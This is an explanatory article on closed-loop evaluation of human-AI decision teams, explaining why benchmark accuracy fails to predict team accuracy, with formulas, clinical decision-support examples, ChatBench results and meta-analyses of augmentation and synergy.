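# Closed-loop evaluation of human-AI decision systems, and how it differs from static model benchmarks

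## What closed-loop evaluation is and how a static benchmark differs

Closed-loop evaluation tests artificial intelligence (AI) that supports human decisions. It measures the decisions people make while they work with a model, whereas a static benchmark measures the model's answers to a fixed set of questions. Closed-loop evaluation suits tasks in which a person makes the final decision, such as a doctor choosing a treatment or a judge ruling on bail.

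For example, clinicians at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, type up each visit in an electronic medical record. Whenever a clinician finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes so far to a large language model. The tool then shows a colour, a reason for the colour and an action to consider (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. A red flag might appear when a clinician prescribes an antibiotic that the patient does not need. The tool cannot change the prescription, so the clinician decides whether to delete it or keep it.

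The clinician in this scene is the *operator*, the person who uses the model's output and makes or approves the decision. The *interface* is everything between the operator and the model, including the fields that trigger a call, the instructions sent with the notes, the colours and the pop-up. Operator, interface and model together form the *team*, and a closed-loop evaluation measures the team as one system. The same advice from the same model can be less useful if the interface delivers it a few minutes later. Penda's developers at first considered calling the model only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. Testing showed that by then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back.

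### What each method computes

A static benchmark needs a set of inputs, a known answer for each, and a rule for scoring. Its result is an average:

$$S_{\text{AI}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s\big(m(x_j),\, g_j\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of test items, *x<sub>j</sub>* is the input of item *j* (a written case description, for instance), and *m(x<sub>j</sub>)* is the model's output for that input. The *ground truth*, *g<sub>j</sub>*, is the standard for judging that output right or wrong. The scoring rule *s* gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so *S*<sub>AI</sub> is the share of right answers. The calculation needs no human participants, and anyone with the same model and items can repeat it overnight. Developers score image classifiers and credit-risk models in much this way, but Cherep, Singh and Maes note in *Position* (2026) that a person then interprets the output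 and decides how to act.

In a closed-loop evaluation the score attaches to that person's decision. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, write *D<sub>it</sub>* for the decision that person *i* makes on the case at time *t*. If *N* operators each decide *T* cases, the average score of their final decisions is

$$S_{\text{team}} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s\big(D_{it},\, g_{it}\big)$$

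where *g<sub>it</sub>* is the ground truth for that case and *s* is the same scoring rule as before. The difference between the two methods lies in what goes into *D*:

$$D_{it} = h_i\big(x_{it},\; m(q_{it}),\; E_{it}\big)$$

The operator has the case itself, *x<sub>it</sub>*, which may be a patient in the room. The model receives only *q<sub>it</sub>*, the part of the case that reaches it, in whatever form it arrives, and returns *m(q<sub>it</sub>)*. *E<sub>it</sub>* is the operator's experience from earlier cases, with and without the model. The function *h<sub>i</sub>* is whatever operator *i* does, through the interface, to turn these inputs into a decision. Nobody can write *h<sub>i</sub>* down, so an evaluator can only give operators cases and record what they decide. This is why the method needs people and costs so much more than a benchmark.

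On the same cases, the team's score and the model's score must be equal if every operator gives the model each case in full and adopts each output unchanged. Then *q* equals *x* and *D* equals *m(x)*, so the operator has no effect. Any departure from this can raise the team's score above the model's or lower it below, and only an experiment can show by how much.

Wang and Baiocchi also consider the outcome, *Y*, for the person whom the decision concerns. When a physician sees an alert, *Y* is the patient's health, which the hospital wants to improve. An evaluator who can observe *Y* may average it instead of *s(D, g)*. Wang and Baiocchi's framework assumes that assistance changes the outcome only by changing the decision, so an alert that no one acts on does nothing for the patient. No benefit in a trial therefore does not necessarily mean the advice was bad, since the tool may have delivered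 good advice in an unhelpful way. The assumption is reasonable for most decision aids, though it could fail if, for example, frequent pop-ups lengthen every visit and leave less time for the next patient.

### Three places where the person changes the result

The last formula contains three openings for the operator's influence, and a static benchmark closes all of them.

**What the model is told (*q*).** The writer of a benchmark item selects the relevant facts and phrases the question. In a clinic the operator does this, often without noticing. AI Consult passes on the current documentation, so a symptom that the clinician heard about but did not type never reaches the model. In a chat the operator also chooses the wording, the follow-up questions and when to stop. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) is built around this difference. It had people work through questions from MMLU,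 a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, in conversation with a model. The dataset also includes answers from the model alone and from people alone.

**What the operator does with the output (*h*).** *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a physician who prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury. An AI system suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may keep the prescription because relieving the patient's acute pain comes first, or she may not have known about the diabetes and change the prescription. A benchmark would give the AI's output a single score, even though it can lead to two different decisions, either of which could be right for the patient.

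**How earlier cases affect later ones (*E*).** A tester can shuffle the items of a static benchmark without changing the score, provided the model handles each one separately. When people make the decisions, earlier cases can affect later ones. Wang and Baiocchi distinguish two such effects by comparing the outcomes of the same case under different histories of assistance. The *habituation effect* is the difference between having had assistance on every case so far and having it now for the first time. The *immediate effect* is the difference that first-time assistance makes, and the two add up to the total effect of working with the model all along. The *skilling effect* is the difference, on a case decided without help, between an operator who had assistance until just before and one who never had any. It would be negative if operators had lost the habit of checking for themselves, and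 positive if the advice had taught them something. Habituation can also help or hurt. An operator who has dismissed twenty needless warnings may dismiss the correct one that follows, while another may have learned which warnings deserve attention.

These influences can also form a loop, as they did during the development of AI Consult. When a clinician typing in one field clicked on a red alert about an earlier field, the software treated the click as a new event and called the model again on half-finished notes. This could produce another red alert and another click. Korom and colleagues report that the engineers found the cycle in testing and changed the trigger. A list of test questions could not have exposed the cycle, because it started only when a person clicked.

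### Where the term comes from

"Closed loop" is a control engineering term for a system whose output returns to its input and corrects the next action, as in a thermostat. During the Second World War, Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in England, applied the idea to people steering a power-driven gun. He looked for a law relating the gunners' movements to the aiming error, so that the mathematics of automatic control could also cover manual control. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974), a report for NATO's aerospace research group, recounts this history and applies the method to pilots. In the simplest case, a display shows the pilot the gap between where the aircraft should be and where it is. The pilot moves the controls to shrink the gap, the aircraft responds, and the display shows the new gap. Pilots adjust their responses to compensate for an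 aircraft's deficiencies, so a description of the pilot alone would not transfer from one aircraft to another. Engineers therefore modelled pilot and aircraft as a single feedback system. The best known result is the crossover model, which *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) presents as a model of the pilot and vehicle together. It describes their combined response with two numbers, an effective time delay and a crossover frequency. The crossover frequency roughly measures how quick a disturbance the pair can still correct.

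More recent work applies the idea to people who use AI. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), for example, treats person and machine as running the same loop of sensing, deciding and acting on a shared task. The analogy with flying is loose in one respect, because a pilot sees an error almost at once, while a clinician may not learn whether a diagnosis was right until weeks later, if ever. In decision support, the loop closes mainly through the operator's exchange with the model and what the operator carries from one case to the next.

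Driving research also uses the term "closed-loop" for tests that involve no person. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes closed-loop simulations in which a simulated car executes its planned path step by step while the surroundings react. An open-loop test compares a single predicted path with a reference. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), an open-loop test gives the driving software situations that an expert driver ended up in, while a closed-loop test gives it situations that it has brought about itself. For example, a car that drifts slightly to the left begins its next move from a position that may not appear in any expert's recording. In closed-loop tests of decision support, later inputs also depend on earlier outputs, but the loop includes a human operator. Readers who see "closed-loop"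 in a paper on AI should therefore check whether the test included a person.

### Whose decision to score

The phrase "human in the loop" is similarly ambiguous. It covers both people who label photographs to train an algorithm and judges who consult an algorithm before they rule. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, argued that the labellers serve the algorithm by making up for what it cannot do, whereas the algorithm serves the judges. They proposed the name "algorithm-in-the-loop" for systems of the second kind. Their example was the risk assessment, a statistical prediction of whether a defendant will miss the trial or be arrested again if released. Because a risk assessment does not itself release or detain anyone, they considered its accuracy and fairness only an indirect concern. They cared more about whether using it makes judges more accurate and fair. A short restatement,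 *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020), names the human's decisions as the primary outcome of interest.

Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* sets three standards for people who make predictions with an algorithm's help. They should predict more accurately than they would without it. They should be able to judge how well they and the algorithm perform, and rely on it accordingly. They should also respond to it without bias by race, gender or other sensitive attributes. An evaluator cannot check any of these from the model's outputs alone. Even a fair risk score could lead to unfair rulings if judges gave it more weight for one group of defendants than for another.

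Natarajan and colleagues reach a similar position from machine learning, under the name "AI-in-the-loop". They distinguish systems by who is in control. A video recommendation system takes corrections from people but selects the videos itself, so the human is in the AI's loop. The physician with the diabetic patient would treat patients whether or not the software existed, so the AI is in her loop. They regard accuracy and related measures as the usual way to evaluate the recommender. For the physician's system, they want evidence of its effect on her and on her goals, such as patients' health, and they consider it essential to remove components and see what changes. They add that the two kinds of system are often nested. For example, spotting a dangerous interaction between two drugs is a well-defined problem that suits automation, but it is part of the much less defined problem of diagnosis.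 By the same reasoning, a static benchmark can be a good test of the inner task but a poor test of the outer one.

Control is harder to assign in practice than these examples suggest. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) adopts the distinction and pairs AI-driven systems, in which people step in selectively, with measures of model or system performance. Natarajan and colleagues themselves list fraud detection as a task to automate, with the AI flagging transactions and humans confirming them. But if an employee's confirmation determines whether the bank blocks a payment, the employee's mistakes affect the result, and the model's accuracy doesn't measure them. A more useful test is whether a person can change the decision before it takes effect. If so, the evaluation should score the final decision, even if the system is labeled AI-driven.

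### Baselines, augmentation and synergy

A team's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose that clinicians who use a model choose the right treatment in 80% of cases. That is an improvement if they would manage 70% without the model, but a decline if they would manage 85%. Evaluators therefore use two baselines. *Human alone* (*S*<sub>human</sub>) is the score when operators decide the same tasks without the model. *AI alone* is the score when the model decides them without the operator, calculated by applying the static formula for *S*<sub>AI</sub> to the cases in the experiment.

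Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define two ways in which a team can succeed against these baselines. *Augmentation* means that the team does better than the human alone:

$$S_{\text{team}} > S_{\text{human}}$$

*Synergy*, which other researchers call complementarity, means that it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone:

$$S_{\text{team}} > \max\big(S_{\text{human}},\, S_{\text{AI}}\big)$$

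If the clinicians score 70% alone, the model 90% alone and the team 80%, there is augmentation without synergy, because the team does better than the clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, keep both definitions and take the better of the two baselines from the same experiment. A study that never runs the model alone can therefore demonstrate augmentation but not synergy.

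The right standard depends on whether AI alone is a real option. Vaccaro and colleagues regard augmentation as a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Elsewhere, they argue, most people tacitly expect synergy, because without it one could use whichever of the two performs better alone. They also point out that some tasks are possible only when a person and a model work together, which means that at least one of the baselines does not exist for those tasks.

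## Why a model's accuracy does not settle the team's accuracy

Two models with the same benchmark score can produce very different results when the same operator uses them, and a model with a higher score can produce worse results. Simple arithmetic explains why, and experiments that test people, models and human-AI teams on the same questions show how large the differences get.

### The range of possible team scores

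Take a decision with two options, such as whether to refer a patient to a specialist. Suppose that the AI alone is right in 90% of cases and the human alone in 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to fail on a case that the human gets wrong than on any other. Out of 100 cases, the expected numbers are:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 72 | 18 |
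| **AI wrong** | 8 | 2 |

The operator forms an opinion, reads the AI's advice and chooses one of the two answers. When they agree, the team is right in 72 cases and wrong in 2. They disagree in the other 26. The team scores 72% if the operator always chooses the wrong answer in those cases, and 98% if the operator always chooses the right one. Accuracies of 90% and 80% are therefore compatible with any team score in that range.

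Where the team lands depends on how the operator handles the disagreements. Let *a* be the share of right AI advice that the operator adopts in those cases, and *r* the share of wrong AI advice that the operator rejects. In percent, the team's accuracy is

$$S_{\text{team}} = 72 + 18a + 8r$$

If the operator adopts 70% of the right advice and rejects 50% of the wrong advice, the team scores 72 + 12.6 + 4 = 88.6%. The team is more accurate than the human alone (80%) but less accurate than the AI alone (90%), which is augmentation without synergy.

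An operator who adopts all of the AI's advice scores 90%, the same as the AI, and one who ignores it all scores 80%. An operator who cannot tell good advice from bad adopts the same share of both and scores somewhere in between. To beat the AI, the operator must gain more from rejecting wrong advice than he loses from rejecting right advice, so 8*r* must exceed 18(1 − *a*). He must therefore reject wrong advice at more than 2.25 times the rate at which he rejects right advice. The operator in the example rejects 50% of wrong advice and 30% of right advice, a ratio of about 1.7, so he scores below the AI.

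Real errors often overlap, although it is convenient to assume they are independent. If the AI fails only on cases that the human also gets wrong, the human cannot catch any of the AI's errors, and the range of possible team accuracy narrows to between 80% and 90%. If the two never fail on the same case, the range widens to between 70% and 100%. The human's and the AI's average scores are not enough to tell which case applies.

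Actual teams fall at very different points in the range. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a trivia tournament in which teams of experienced players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then gave a final answer. The players' first answer was right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly picked AI suggestion 59.4%. At least one of the players' first answer and the two AI suggestions was right 81.2% of the time, and the final answer was right 81.7% of the time. The teams could slightly exceed 81.2% because trivia questions have more than two possible answers, so players sometimes found a right answer that nobody had proposed at first. But the conditions were favourable, because the question writers had aimed for questions on which people and AI systems would make up for each other's weaknesses, and the players could discuss the suggestions.

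Other teams used much less of their potential. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice with explanations but could not converse with it. On average the teams beat both baselines, but they achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain available to someone who always picked whichever of the two answers was right.

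### How a better model can make a worse team

For any pair of accuracies with independent errors, the formula becomes

$$S_{\text{team}} = S_{\text{AI}}S_{\text{human}} + S_{\text{AI}}(1-S_{\text{human}})\,a + (1-S_{\text{AI}})\,S_{\text{human}}\,r$$

Suppose a hospital replaces its 90% model with one that is right in 94% of cases. If operators still adopted 70% of right advice and rejected 50% of wrong advice, the team's score would rise from 88.6% to about 90.8%. But if the new model gives longer explanations that are harder to check, operators may adopt only 55% of its right advice and reject only 40% of its wrong advice. The team would then score 75.2 + 10.3 + 1.9, or about 87.5%, which is about one point lower than before, even though the model is four points more accurate.

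These shares can change even if the model stays the same. In the experiment behind *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers received recommendations from an AI that was 85% accurate. Every worker did better with the recommendations, but the improvement was smaller when other people could see how much a worker relied on the AI. This visibility kept one in four of the workers who would otherwise have surpassed the AI's accuracy from doing so. The AI's benchmark accuracy would be 85% in both conditions.

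A reversal can also come from too much trust. Suppose careful operators adopt 90% of the 90% model's right advice and reject 90% of its wrong advice, which brings them to 95.4% accuracy. If the 94% model seems so reliable that they adopt all its advice without checking, they drop to 94%. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* formally models how a better AI gives people less reason to make an effort. He then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help. According to Big Think, the recruiters with the higher-quality AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly, and did worse than those with the lower-quality AI.

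Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, showed that the most accurate model may not be the best teammate even if the operator is perfectly rational. Their operator sees a recommendation together with the model's confidence in it, and either accepts the recommendation or solves the case unaided. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one costs *β* points. Solving a case costs a further *λ* points in time and effort. If the model's confidence is *p* and the operator takes it at face value, accepting earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*β* on average. Solving earns *S*<sub>human</sub> − (1 − *S*<sub>human</sub>)*β* − *λ*. The operator therefore accepts whenever the confidence is at least

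$$c = S_{\text{human}} - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

Below this threshold, the operator ignores the model, so the model's accuracy there does not affect the result. For an operator who is right 90% of the time, with *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.5, the threshold is 65%.

In this hypothetical example, the less accurate model produces the more accurate team. Out of 100 cases, Model A is certain and right in 50. In the other 50 it is 64% confident and gets 32 right, for an accuracy of 82%. Model B is certain and right in 60 cases. In the other 40 it does no better than a coin toss and gets 20 right, for an accuracy of 80%. The operator accepts the answers the model is certain of and solves the other cases unaided, getting 90% of them right. Model A's higher accuracy doesn't help her because it comes from the uncertain cases, where she doesn't use the model's answers. With Model A, she solves 50 cases and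 gets 45 right, so the team is right in 95. With Model B, she solves only 40 and gets 36 right, so the team is right in 96 and she has ten fewer cases to solve.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether they could train such models deliberately. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, with two types of model for each. Training for the team's expected payoff instead of the model's own accuracy raised that payoff in 10 of the 12 comparisons, though it usually made the model somewhat less accurate. But the expected payoff depends on how confident the model was in the right answer. When they measured the payoff from the actual decisions, it improved in only 3 of the 12 comparisons, all on artificial data. The study also used equations to represent the operators instead of testing people. The results show that the most accurate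 model can be the wrong choice, but they give little indication of how often that happens.

### ChatBench: the same questions alone and together

ChatBench provides the most direct evidence on language models. It uses 396 questions from the MMLU exam: 228 in elementary, high school and college mathematics, 84 in physics and 84 on moral scenarios. Chang and colleagues removed faulty questions using an earlier team's annotations and their own check.

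The main study had 650 participants in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot. The software randomly assigned each person to one of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, without telling them which. It also assigned them to one of two conditions. In the *answer-first* condition, people had to answer each question themselves before they could use the chatbot. In the *direct-to-AI* condition, they could use it immediately. Everyone had to send the chatbot at least one message per question but could otherwise use it as they liked.

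Participants earned $5.00 plus 10 cents for each right answer. The bonus was meant to make them try as hard as someone with a real question, but it also gave them a reason to cheat with a search engine or another chatbot. Chang and colleagues checked for this in a pilot, where accuracy was only three points higher with the bonus than without it. In 63 of the 66 cases where someone changed a wrong answer to a right one after chatting, the new answer was the one the study's chatbot had given.

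The researchers measured AI alone in two main ways, asking each model every question 50 times. The *letter-only* method, common on public leaderboards, requires the model to reply with a single letter from A to D. In the *free-text* method, the model receives only the question and the options and replies in free text, from which GPT-4o extracts the chosen option. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The letter-only column is for prompts that began with five solved examples, and the team column is for the direct-to-AI condition.

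| Model and subject | Human alone | AI alone, letter-only | AI alone, free-text | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary mathematics | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, high school mathematics | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, elementary mathematics | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 |
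| Llama-3.1-8b, high school mathematics | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, college mathematics | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, physics | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, moral scenarios | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 |

Across the ten combinations and both conditions, the team's accuracy differed from the model's letter-only score by 21 percentage points on average, and from its free-text score by 10. No simple correction would fix this, because the differences go in both directions. In physics, people with GPT-4o scored 13 points below the model's free-text accuracy, while on moral scenarios, people with Llama-3.1-8b scored 23 points above that model's free-text accuracy. The Llama team still did worse than people without any AI (72% against 79%), though this difference could be due to chance.

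GPT-4o led Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points on average in free-text answers, but once people used the models, the lead shrank to 9 points in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 points in the answer-first condition. A buyer who looked only at the benchmark would greatly overestimate what the larger model adds. Chang and colleagues note that a small model running on the user's own device might be the better choice in some circumstances.

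People still did better overall with GPT-4o, so ChatBench found a smaller gap between the models but not a reversal. An earlier study, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), did find reversals. It had 342 people answer MMLU questions with and without one of four language models. On nutrition questions, TextBabbage was the least accurate model alone but tied for the best result as an assistant. On US foreign policy, Davinci was the best model alone and Jumbo the worst, but people did better with Jumbo. These reversals rest on only six questions per subject, and the models are long obsolete.

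Averages over a subject can also hide differences between the model's accuracy and the team's on individual questions. In ChatBench, the correlation between the model's free-text accuracy on a question and the team's accuracy was about 0.45. Few people answered each question, which lowers the correlation, but Chang and colleagues calculate that it would still have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if teams had simply reproduced the model's accuracy. Free-text accuracy was even worse at predicting how much people would improve with help, with a correlation of about 0.26. A formula fitted to both free-text accuracy and human-alone accuracy predicted team accuracy somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.63 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.55 in the other. Even together, the two scores therefore predict the team's result on a question only roughly.

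A person's score without AI also does not determine their score with it. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the ChatBench data, estimating each participant's ability alone and with the AI separately and adjusting for question difficulty. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 in the full sample and 0.64 among participants who had answered more questions alone, which made the estimates more precise. The people who did best without AI were likely to do well with it, but were not certain to remain the best.

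### What people and models did in the conversations

To find out where the differences came from, Chang and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-4o classify the conversations. Only 34% mirrored the benchmark, meaning that the person began with a near-exact version of the question, the model gave an answer, and the person submitted that answer.

People sometimes submitted wrong answers to questions that the model had answered correctly in all 50 free-text attempts. This happened in more than 300 conversations with GPT-4o. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of them, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%, so most of these errors cannot be explained by people rejecting a right answer. With Llama-3.1-8b, the right answer appeared in just 23% of such conversations.

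The main reason was that people asked a related but different question, often leaving out information the model needed. In 69% of the harmful conversations with GPT-4o, the opening message was not a close version of the original question. One ChatBench question says that a number rounded to the nearest hundred is 500, and asks which of four numbers it could not have been. Someone who types only "what rounds to 500?" will get a range of numbers and must still compare it with the options. Leaving out one condition of a mathematics problem can also change the answer.

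The formula for *S*<sub>team</sub> omits this effect because it holds the model's accuracy fixed. In a conversation, an operator who adopts every answer the model gives can still score below the model's benchmark result.

Language models score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, but an exam question already contains the symptoms that matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes replied with misleading or incorrect information (Nature Asia, 2026).

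Some people appear to be better than others at writing messages that get good replies from a model. Riedl and Weidmann used language models to rate how far each ChatBench participant's messages took account of what information the chatbot had and what it could do. People with higher ratings got better replies and did better with the AI, but their ratings did not reliably predict how well they did alone. This evidence is only suggestive because the ratings come from the messages, and a clear message may get a good reply whether or not its writer thought about what information the chatbot had.

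Chang and colleagues also examined questions that a model almost always got wrong alone but that people answered correctly after chatting with it. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the right answer, apparently because of how the person asked. In about 10%, the model began with a wrong or unclear answer and corrected itself during the conversation. In the remaining half or so, the person chose the right option although the model never gave it. This happened especially often with Llama-3.1-8b, which made more mistakes. Some of these successes must be luck, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

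The harmful and helpful departures explain why the gap between the models shrank. GPT-4o was so accurate on its own that an imprecise question was more likely to hurt than help, and its teams scored below its free-text accuracy on 57% of questions and above it on 15%. People using Llama-3.1-8b lost accuracy in the same way but had more model errors to correct, and these teams scored below the model's free-text accuracy on 39% of questions and above it on 44%. The chatbots still helped on balance. In the answer-first condition, 54% of people's wrong answers became right after the conversation, while 10% of their right answers became wrong.

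### How much of the gap comes from the benchmark's prompt

A critic could object that ChatBench mostly exposes a bad way of running benchmarks. A model that may reply only with a letter cannot work through a calculation first. GPT-4o scored 74% on elementary mathematics when limited to a letter and 99% when it could answer freely. Letting the model answer freely removes about half of the 21-point average difference, and a better prompt might remove more.

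The choice of prompt can decide whether a team shows synergy, meaning that it scores higher than both the person alone and the model alone. In high school mathematics, people scored 41% alone and 70% with GPT-4o. The model alone scored 49% when it answered with only a letter and 85% when it answered in free text, so the team shows synergy against the first model score but not the second.

The same problem affects the reanalysis by Riedl and Weidmann, who report that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. They put accuracy without a person at 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama-3.1-8b, and find that this 32-point gap shrinks to about 6 points when a person is involved. The 71% and 39% figures match ChatBench's letter-only scores when each subject is weighted by its number of questions. With the same weighting, the models' free-text scores are about 87% and 64%, while direct-to-AI teams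 with GPT-4o score about 78%. Those teams therefore outperform GPT-4o only when its letter-only score is the baseline. Riedl and Weidmann have further evidence of synergy, including gains on questions that the AI could not solve alone. But if they identified those questions from letter-only answers, the models could have solved some of them in an ordinary reply.

But a better prompt does not remove the difference. The remaining 10 points and the correlation of 0.45 come from the comparison with free-text answers, already the more realistic of the two comparisons. No single prompt could reproduce what hundreds of people type when each words the question differently.

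Chang and colleagues probably widened the gap by disabling copying and pasting of the question. They did this partly to keep people from using other tools and partly to prevent conversations that consisted only of the pasted text. They argue that people with a real question usually have it in their heads, with nothing to paste, and that the free-text score already estimates what pasting would achieve. The strength of this defence depends on the task. A lawyer can paste in a contract clause word for word, so a well-prompted benchmark may come close to measuring how the model will perform for her. But a doctor has to put a patient's condition into words, so the choice of words is part of what an evaluation has to measure.

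### Results with newer models

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b date from 2024, and current models are far more accurate. By the formula, this makes synergy harder to achieve. If a model is 99% accurate, a human is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent, the human could correct fewer than one model error per 100 cases, but would have nearly 20 chances to replace correct advice with a wrong answer. For the team to beat the model, the human would have to reject wrong advice about 25 times as readily as correct advice.

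A study with models from 2025 fits this expectation on most of its tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biological training access to several leading models and compared their answers with those of the models alone. The models alone often did better, scoring 60.5% on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, compared with 42.2% for the assisted novices. The assisted novices did better on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult problems from many fields, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. That result is less certain, because a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted in full online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting answers to it early. Models have also improved greatly on this exam since then, so the comparison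 might come out differently today.

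## Choosing the comparisons: human alone, AI alone and the two together

Organisations usually evaluate a human-AI team to inform a decision. One hospital may be deciding whether to buy a model. Another, whose radiologists already use one, may be deciding whether to keep that arrangement or let the model read scans alone. The evaluation needs a baseline that matches what the hospital would otherwise do.

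| Decision | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| Whether to give operators a model, when a person must decide | Team against human alone |
| Whether to replace operators with the model | AI alone against human alone, and against the team if there is one |
| Whether to keep the team, when either partner could decide alone | Team against human alone and team against AI alone |

Many studies compare the human-AI team only with the human alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 67 compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without AI. Only 36 of the 67 also reported how the AI did alone.

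A gain from adding AI is hard to interpret without a score for the AI alone. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), physicians working on five cases averaged 28.97 points for quality unaided and 33.62 with a language model. They did much better with the model, but added no measurable improvement to the 33.80 it scored alone. Five cases are too few to rule out a small contribution from the physicians.

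A result that shows no gain is just as ambiguous. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so it could have helped them much more than it did. A hospital that knew only the first two scores might look for a better model, when it would do better to change the interface or train its staff.

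### What pooled experiments show

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled original experiments that reported numerical scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, with enough statistics to calculate an effect size. They searched three databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and 74 of 5,126 papers qualified. These papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several conditions or measures.

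To combine scores on different scales, they used Hedges' *g*:

$$g = J \times \frac{\text{team's mean score} - \text{baseline's mean score}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

*J* is a correction for small samples and is slightly below 1. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means the team did about 5 points better.

The average team beat the human alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but fell short of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), so there was augmentation without synergy. The results varied widely, and chance explained only about 2% of the variation in synergy.

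The type of task accounted for some of this variation. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, teams fell short of the better baseline by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text, they beat that baseline by 0.19. The creation result is based on 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

Which partner was stronger mattered more. Teams beat both baselines by 0.46 when the human was better than the AI, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks:

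| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This may be true, but part of the pattern arises because the human had the final say in over 95% of the systems they studied. An operator who ignores the AI will match the better of the two solo baselines if the human is stronger, but fall below it if the AI is stronger. The hotel-review team gained 14 points from working with the AI, compared with 9 for the bird team, but failed to achieve synergy because the humans started 18 points behind the AI.

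Two statistical problems bias the averages in opposite directions. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over the human alone, which suggests that studies without such gains were less likely to be published. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this bias for synergy. But when the human and the AI are about equally good, the higher of their two measured averages is likely to owe some of its lead to luck. The team is then compared with a baseline that is slightly too high, so synergy is underestimated.

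### Newer reviews

The 2024 results describe an earlier generation of systems, most of which did not use generative AI. Results were changing even within that period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect on synergy in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

*AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro and colleagues, updates the earlier review for generative AI. On a schedule, AI agents search for peer-reviewed experiments, screen them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 release contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Human-AI teams beat the human alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) but fell short of the better of the human alone and the AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

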